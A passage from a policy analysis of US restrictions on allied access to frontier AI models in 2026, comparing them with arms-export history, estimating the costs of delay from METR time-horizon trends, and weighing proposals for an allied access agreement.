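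The statistical work on armed drones by Horowitz and his colleagues is closer to that question, because it tracked which countries sought and obtained a weapon. But it covers only one kind of weapon and doesn't measure the time between request and delivery. A researcher could collect service and delivery dates for many weapons, but refusals would be harder to find. Washington refused to accept Taiwan's letter asking for F-16s in 2006, so a list of formal requests might not include that one. According to DeVore and Jones, export statistics also omit many components and the weapons that foreign factories build under licence.

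### Delivered goods and hosted access

A supplier can't take back an aircraft after delivery, even if the buyer becomes an enemy, as Iran did. It therefore has good reason to review the sale carefully, which takes time. Giving foreigners early access to a hosted model is less risky because the provider can withdraw it later, but this also makes their access less secure.

Buyers can also judge an aircraft more easily than a hosted AI model. Venezuela's air force could fly the F-16/79 before turning it down. The provider of a hosted model can tighten the safeguards for some customers or change the model's settings without renaming it. A foreign user would have to keep testing the model to notice, and might not know what Americans were getting.

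Copies of a model cost almost nothing to make, so buyers don't have to wait for them to be manufactured. Fable 5 returned worldwide the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. If the United States had agreed to sell Japan the F-22, a usable one would have taken about seven years to arrive. But running a model takes chips, which are scarce. Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If demand grows faster than that, providers will have to choose whom to serve, much as American officials chose who would get Patriot missiles first.

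In such a shortage, a provider could leave every foreign account open but limit how many questions each customer may ask. It could also reassign chips from customers in Tokyo to customers in Chicago within minutes, and switch them back the next day. Unlike buyers in a queue for missiles, foreign users would get the newest model on time but be able to do less with it.

### How far behind a delay leaves a user

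A short delay matters more when a technology improves quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

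If that rate continues, a delay of *m* months leaves a user behind by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6). A 90-day delay (about 2.96 months) is 0.82 doublings, or a factor of about 1.77. When the newest model can handle a 27-hour task, the delayed user's model can handle one of about 15 hours.

| Delay | Factor | Delayed user's task length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 27 hours |
| 18 days | 1.12 | 24 hours |
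| 30 days | 1.21 | 22 hours |
| 90 days | 1.77 | 15 hours |
| 1 year | About 10 | 2.7 hours |

The formula is useful only for fairly short delays. For Britain's twelve-year wait for nuclear weapon designs, it would give 40 doublings, or a factor of about a trillion, which isn't credible.

Even for short delays, it assumes that progress is smooth and that every new model reaches the user equally late, but progress comes in jumps. A user who loses access for 18 days between releases may miss nothing, while one who loses it on the day of a big release falls behind by the whole improvement.

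The formula also assumes a constant rate. With METR's (2026) doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, a 90-day delay gives a factor of only 1.34. The rate could also rise further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a separate METR assessment, which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

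The factors in the table are much more certain than the hours in its last column. In an earlier version of its tests, METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for such uncertainty. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, which would put the factor for 90 days between about 1.7 and 1.9. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

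### Why task length is not usefulness

A model that can do tasks 1.77 times as long is not 1.77 times as useful, because the same increase in length can be a small improvement or a large one. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty does not rise evenly with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

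Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse when success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

OpenAI acknowledges in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' results on real research are uneven too. The agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They passed 79 percent of the checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for running models. So on OpenAI's own research, agents succeed about half the time on tasks that take a few hours, not 27 hours.

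Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is larger still when a company needs reliable work. He calculates that, at 80 percent success, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the tasks models handle inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. These ratios are rough because they compare an estimate from one set of tests with company records of quite different work. He is right, though, that a business should not assume it can safely hand over jobs as long as METR's estimates.

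How much a delay matters depends on what the user needs. An office that uses a model to write letters would hardly notice being 90 days behind. An 18-day delay could seriously harm a power company trying to find a software flaw before attackers do, if only the newest model can find the flaw.

Waiting can have advantages. DeVore and Jones point out that countries that adopt military technology later avoid paying for American failures, such as the $5 billion the US Navy spent on the A-12 aircraft without getting a prototype. Similarly, a company that gets a model later may benefit from the faults earlier users found. This argument supports waiting by choice more than it supports being forced to wait.

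### How a substitute shortens the lag

A user who can't get the newest model can use the best one available elsewhere. The *effective lag* is therefore the official delay or the gap between the withheld model and the best substitute, whichever is smaller.

Suppose the best substitute is three months behind, close to the 93 days that Raschka calculated for Kimi K3.1 Pro. An official delay of 18 days leaves the user 18 days behind, because waiting is better than switching. If the delay is a year, the user can switch to the substitute and be only three months behind. The same is true of a permanent refusal, provided the gap stays the same. On METR's measure, the length of tasks a model can complete, the user would be behind by a factor of about 1.8 instead of 10 after a year. This is approximate, because Raschka calculated the gap from a general index rather than from task lengths.

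The gap has varied. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The gap is longer for the users with most to lose from a long refusal. An ally that refuses to run Chinese models would have to use Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind, and the factor would rise to about 3. In cybersecurity, Barry reports a gap of six to seven months, which gives a factor of between 3 and 4.

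Some older lags also look shorter if they are counted only until a country built or bought an alternative. Britain began receiving shared weapon information thirteen years after the United States first used the bomb, but it tested its own bomb after seven. Iraq had Chinese armed drones within a year or two of failing to get American ones, though they were not equal substitutes. Japan had no substitute for the F-22 that could shorten its wait.

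## Arguments for and against expecting lasting restrictions on AI

Washington has so far withheld AI from allies for weeks or months, and people disagree about whether a lasting policy will follow. The main positions predate the restrictions. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy (2024) used dozens of interviews to divide American opinion into three camps. Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced AI within a small group of allies. Supporters of diffusion want to spread American AI abroad as fast as possible. Supporters of leverage would trade access for concessions, one country at a time.

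Even supporters of restrictions expected the countries with access to include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The June 2026 order cut off all seven. The case for restrictions was originally about countries like Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and parts of it are much weaker when applied to close allies.

### A narrow lead over China

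After the Cold War, the United States could sell its technology almost everywhere without worrying much about who gained from it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that China's rise has ended this freedom. Against a near-equal rival, the gap between the two sides matters more than how much each gains. The same frontier model can write business software and look for flaws in a rival's military networks, so an ordinary commercial sale may shift the balance of power.

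This argument is most persuasive if progress is fast. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in a widely read 2024 memo that breakthroughs within a few years could transform economies and weapons. If so, a lead of a few months might be decisive, and a government would tolerate considerable anger from allies to keep it.

For the opposite view, Winter-Levy cites the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that general-purpose technologies such as electricity have changed the balance of power slowly, as countries learned to use them throughout their economies. On that view, being first to develop a model matters less than using it widely.

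The argument also does little to justify restricting allies. If a Japanese company gets a model on the same day as an American company, the American lead over China is unchanged, unless the model or its output reaches China through Japan. Restricting Japan to protect that lead makes sense only if Japanese users are a serious source of leaks.

### Theft, copying and misuse

Supporters of control worry about leaks. Winter-Levy cites the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015, and notes that spying would be easier in a data centre in the spies' own country. A host government could also seize the data centre. If more countries developed frontier AI, safety might also get worse, because developers racing several rivals would have less time for testing.

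Most of these dangers come from exporting chips or model weights, and an ally with hosted access receives neither. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recommends renting out American computing power for this reason. The provider can check customers' identities, watch for prohibited uses and refuse service.

Hosted access still allows distillation and misuse, but a rule based on customers' security would guard against these better than one based on nationality. The people behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February were already lying about who they were and could pose as Americans as easily as Britons. American organisations with access to Mythos could also leak it.

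Officials may keep trying to control models because chip controls have disappointed them. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* says that China found other ways to get computing power and train capable models, and that the chip controls needed cooperation from allies, who proved difficult. Officials would still have this reason to control models after any single dispute with Anthropic ended.

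### Control that is cheap and reversible

Chicago Policy Review argues that restrictions on hosted AI are easier to enforce than restrictions on delivered goods, because the provider keeps control of the model. Officials also don't have to predict whether an ally will still be friendly in thirty years.

However, the power to withdraw access later is also a good reason to grant it now, so easy control makes revocable access likely rather than refusal.

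A lasting restriction may also be hard to defend in court. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the June order on 23 June. The company relies partly on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authority from Congress for executive decisions of great economic or political importance. The doctrine was central to the Supreme Court's February ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs. If courts applied it to AI, a lasting restriction would need a new law, which Congress might not pass.

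The political damage comes later and is harder to measure. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, told CEPA that Europe could not keep relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

### Access as a bargaining tool

The Trump administration has been open about wanting something in return for American technology. Axios describes the administration's AI restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances, in which shared values are no longer enough. Winter-Levy writes that Washington might ask for distance from the Chinese company Huawei, military bases, better trade terms and votes at the United Nations, among other things.

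Such bargaining depends on officials judging the value of access correctly. If they ask for too much, they lose the deal and perhaps the customer. Some allies also rule out certain concessions. In July, as the EU sought access to Mythos, a European Commission spokesman said that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". One industry source told Winter-Levy that country-by-country allowances would become a "trustometer", which every government would read as a ranking of how much Washington trusted each of them.

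Leverage also requires the United States to let some allies have what they want. Congress could get nothing from Japan in return for the F-22 while its own law forbade any sale. A government that sees AI as a bargaining tool will therefore probably attach conditions to access and change them often, but it has little reason to refuse access permanently.

### The forecast of "export-grade intelligence"

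Chicago Policy Review combines several of these arguments into a forecast that the United States will go on exporting chips, cloud services and many models, giving foreigners broad access below the frontier but only selective access to the strongest systems. Countries would get different versions of the same American system, which could vary in performance, tools, updates, monitoring and how much warning a country got before losing access. This arrangement would sort countries by how capable a model they could use, rather than by how many chips they could buy, as the Diffusion Rule would have done.

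The essay expects "a Lockheed Martin security layer over Microsoft economics", in which Washington neither owns the developers nor closes the market. American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion in private investment in 2025. The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google were worth up to $200 million each, together less than 0.3 percent of that investment, so the government can't simply buy compliance. Developers also need customers all over the world, and Washington gains influence when foreign economies run on American platforms.

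Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia, and some European states, would then negotiate for better models, shorter delays and guarantees against sudden withdrawal. Other partners would get more limited versions, with closer monitoring and less notice. The essay argues that Europe lacks the cheap energy, large cloud companies and unified capital market to pay for one frontier model after another. It predicts that Europe would seek enforceable rights to American models while building its own capacity wherever losing access would be intolerable. It also argues that turning to China would create a deeper dependence that would be harder to escape.

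All this depends on American models staying far enough ahead to be worth having, and on allies believing the terms will hold. If Washington acts too broadly or unpredictably, it may speed up the development of the alternatives it wants to prevent.

Some events fit the forecast well. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations first, and a month after the essay appeared, Britain successfully lobbied for early access for its testers. But no developer is publicly known to have given Japanese customers a weaker version of a model than it gives similar American customers. Fable has stronger safeguards than Mythos for nearly everyone, including most Americans. The essay also gives no dates or probabilities, and "selective access at the top" would still be an accurate description if banks in Tokyo and Chicago both had to wait. A better test would be whether two equally secure organisations,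 one American and one allied, got the same model on the same day.

The essay's comparison with arms exports also needs some correction. F-35 partners got much the same aircraft as the American forces but still depend on American support, so a fighter is less fixed once delivered than the essay claims. Allies might similarly get AI models as good as the American ones but with no assurance of keeping them. Their access would then be revocable, but without the tiers of capability that the essay predicts.

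### Foreign revenue

Developers have committed enormous sums to computing power. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal nearly twelve years of revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing, which would be much harder without foreign customers. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the government's intervention in releases "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. In the filing, Anthropic warns that limits on customers and deployment could shrink its market, although *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) describes this warning mainly in connection with Chinese users.

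That makes it unlikely that the United States will close the whole foreign market, but it is much weaker evidence against restrictions on the most capable models. Developers presumably earn most of their money from models that anyone can buy, and Anthropic could still sell Fable abroad if it lost every foreign Mythos customer. The company also had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could survive a temporary restriction.

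### Where refused customers go

David Sacks thinks restrictions will make the United States lose the AI race with China. When the government asked OpenAI to stage the release of GPT-5.6, he recalled Trump's earlier policy of favouring innovation and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had earlier expressed the idea behind this view: "Winning the AI race = market share."

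Historical examples give some support to the argument that export restrictions harm the country imposing them. Winter-Levy reports the view that American controls on commercial satellites helped foreign space industries grow, and that British bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly hurt British manufacturers. Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy organisation, adds that unpredictability is also harmful. A company that has once lost access to its model without warning may choose a slightly worse Chinese one, especially if it is cheaper.

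In late 2025 Sacks warned that China was exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries. AI Frontiers replied that Huawei was not yet exporting its AI chips, because its estimated output of 805,000 that year fell far short of demand in China. This answers Sacks's claim about chips but not his claim about models, which foreigners can download and run on American hardware, as AI Frontiers says many Western companies already do.

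*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an article from Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the end of the June order as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while rivals offer something similar. The order's end is poor evidence for that, because American customers had lost access to Fable too. Nobody has yet seen how long the government would keep up a restriction that affected only foreigners.

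Sacks's argument also depends on whether Washington withholds all American models or only delays access to the newest. A Spanish company that can't buy any American model has a strong reason to use a Chinese one, but a company that only gets the newest model late has much less reason to switch.

### Defenders in allied countries

Restricting a model that finds software flaws may mostly deprive defenders of it, because attackers ignore export rules. The security specialists who objected to the June order made this argument in an open letter, which had more than 100 signatories by the time *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on it. They said it was dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason when Chinese models were "only months behind".

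The letter also said that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that many signatories regularly used other models. This weakens the letter's first point, unless the newest model saves defenders time they can't spare.

A weakness in an ally's systems can also harm the United States. A hacker who gets into a European bank may be able to reach its American partners, and American forces in Germany and Japan depend partly on local power and communications. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that leading specialists thought the June order had weakened collective cyber defence and pushed allies away.

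But Washington can do much of what is needed to protect allies without opening access to everyone. American companies can repair software that allies use, and the government can approve access for particular foreign defenders. According to Axios, the EU already had GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's model for security work, in early July while it waited for Mythos. The need to protect allies is therefore a strong argument against leaving them with nothing, but it is compatible with selective access.

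Allies have not always jointly pressed the United States over access to frontier AI models. Before the July NATO summit in Ankara, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the dispute would be discussed only informally there.

### Foreign staff

The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A developer that could not let some of its researchers work on its newest model would make slower progress and might lose those researchers to a foreign rival. Even people who disagree about exports tend to support immigration by highly skilled workers. Winter-Levy found that nearly all the analysts and companies he studied wanted to make it easier.

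The government could solve most of the problem by exempting vetted foreign employees, much as the Biden administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed export rule. It could still restrict their home countries, as Congress did in 1946 when it cut Britain off from nuclear information even though British scientists had helped build the atomic bomb.

### What NATO received when it bought Maven

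Military AI is a more direct test of how the United States treats allies. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. The project led to the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources on one map and helps officers choose targets. The system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

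NATO bought its own version on 25 March 2025, about two years after an American army corps was using the system in exercises. The project had begun about eight years before the purchase, but the system did not exist in 2017. The purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by NCIA, the alliance's communications agency. There is no public sign that the United States had refused an earlier request.

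Some allies may have had access to Maven even before NATO bought it. Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that, according to a representative of NATO's military headquarters, the system was by then already "active and proven across nine different NATO nations". It is unclear from the statement whether the allies' own forces were using it or only American units based in those countries.

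It is harder to say whether NATO got a reduced version. Its agency called the software "customized", and AIN's *NATO acquires the Palantir military AI system* (2025) notes that the US military uses its own version. Neither source names anything Palantir removed. The known differences are in what each side connects to the software.

| | American Maven | NATO's Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | Claude, until the Pentagon ordered suppliers to remove it | Any model, including those of Mistral and Meta |
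| Connections | 179 data sources at one American command in 2024 | 15 systems in less than a year |
| Users' own additions | Tools for building AI assistants | Just under 50 new applications |

The numbers in the second row measure different things, so they do not show that NATO's version is twelve times poorer. But a targeting system's usefulness is limited by the intelligence it receives, and the American version includes a tool for deciding what information officials may release to partners. An allied officer could therefore have the same software as an American officer but see fewer targets on the map.

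Claude ran on American classified networks from late 2024, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply models for them. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a group of models for American national security agencies, available only to people working in classified settings. Anthropic said these models were less likely to refuse to work with classified material. It did not offer them to allied governments, but they were not necessarily more intelligent than the models those governments could buy.

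NATO's system reached full technical capability in June 2026 and is approved for the alliance's classified network, according to SHAPE's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). More models are planned. NATO's use of models from Mistral and Meta, neither of which made the strongest models in 2026, may therefore reflect Europe's wish for its own suppliers or the work of approving software for classified networks, as much as any American restriction.

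On the available evidence, the United States shared the platform fairly quickly but kept some models and probably some intelligence for itself. NATO is a favourable case, though, because an American general commands its forces in Europe, an American colonel runs its Maven programme, and American troops would fight beside the users. An ally that wanted the system only for its own operations might not do as well.

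Having Maven has not stopped allies from looking for alternatives. The Dutch parliament called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and France tested its own command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, questioned whether France should "adopt Maven blindly".

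### Proposals for an allied access agreement

Several writers want something between open access and a lasting American monopoly. Under a framework proposed in Chicago Policy Review, the United States would tell each ally what determines the level of capability it gets, when Washington may restrict it, and how the ally is protected from sudden withdrawal. Hosted access and transfers of model weights would have separate rules. In return, allies with the best access would accept common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, control who used the models and limit onward transfers. Washington could still cut access in an emergency but would stop using that power as a routine bargaining tool.

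Published criteria carry a risk. The AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos told Axios that developers might design models to do well on whatever tests the rules used. The government could reduce that risk by publishing the security conditions for customers while keeping the model tests secret.

Rasser focuses on how the government makes decisions. He wants Congress to create an agency that reviews frontier models for 30 days before release, mostly while developers do their own testing. For an urgent threat, the agency would conduct a 72-hour review and could then issue a temporary order, with a written decision due within 30 days. It might require only a repair and monitoring for a narrow way around a model's safeguards, but could restrict access for a more serious one.

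The deadlines alone would have done little for allies in June, because the order ended after 18 days and a written decision would not have been due for 30. The option of a milder response would have mattered more, since Commerce could have demanded a repair while people kept using Fable. Rasser would build on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need many more staff. It has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would cost $84 million a year.

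Under Rasser's plan, the United States and its allies would first recognise each other's security evaluations, then agree on common tests, and only much later align their export controls. A British company would not have to repeat an American review, and American officials could rely on work by Britain's AI Security Institute.

The German Marshall Fund, a think tank that works on relations between America and Europe, suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access. It considers the existing international export control groups too slow because they have many members and decide by consensus. A working group might prevent a long dispute, but it could hardly meet in time to stop a sudden order like the one in June.

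*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more ambitious joint project, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Access to advanced chips would be the incentive to join, and allies would own part of the technology, as F-35 partners did to a small degree. This is the hardest proposal to get Washington to accept, because the United States would have to share control over something its companies can already build alone.

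The companies have asked for an agreement too. At a lunch during the June G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with binding safety rules and structured access to advanced models, according to the German Marshall Fund. They had an interest in such a coalition because it would protect their foreign sales.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns governments that buy AI from abroad against assuming that the best AI will always be available somewhere, and against building a national model at any cost. Leicht wants middle powers to work out how they would import frontier AI before they urgently need it.

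So far, governments have made more progress on what allies must do than on what they are entitled to. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, Britain, India and the Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They promised to do more to protect AI technology that could give a hostile power a large military or intelligence advantage, according to a Korean report citing the Financial Times (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*). They also plan joint working groups, but the report mentions no promise of access in return.

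A guarantee would also need to survive a change of president. Roosevelt's 1944 promise to Britain had little effect after his death, while the 1958 nuclear agreement, which rested on an act of Congress, has lasted much longer.

### Disagreements about facts and about aims

More evidence could settle some of these disputes. Winter-Levy thinks supporters of control and diffusion often disagree because they expect AI to transform the world at different speeds, and the next few years should show who is closer to the truth. Developers could compare the number of theft and distillation attempts they trace to allied customers with the number they trace to American ones. Sales figures after a restriction would show how many customers left for Chinese models and how many came back.

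Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. One reason the White House wanted to see new models before Britain did was that the developers were American. If British users never leaked anything, an official who only wanted both countries ahead of China would have no reason to delay Britain's access, but one who wanted American companies ahead of British ones still would.

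People also differ on what Washington may fairly ask in return for access. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would use access to get better AI safety and security, while others would also ask for trade concessions or diplomatic support. Allies have to decide how much they value independence. A French minister could prefer Mistral's model even while accepting that an American one is better, cheaper and very unlikely to be cut off.

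Deciding who is a trusted partner takes both technical checks and political judgment. Inspectors can check whether a Polish power company protects its passwords and computers, but they can't establish whether Poland will still be an ally in twenty years, or how much risk the United States should take on the assumption that it will.
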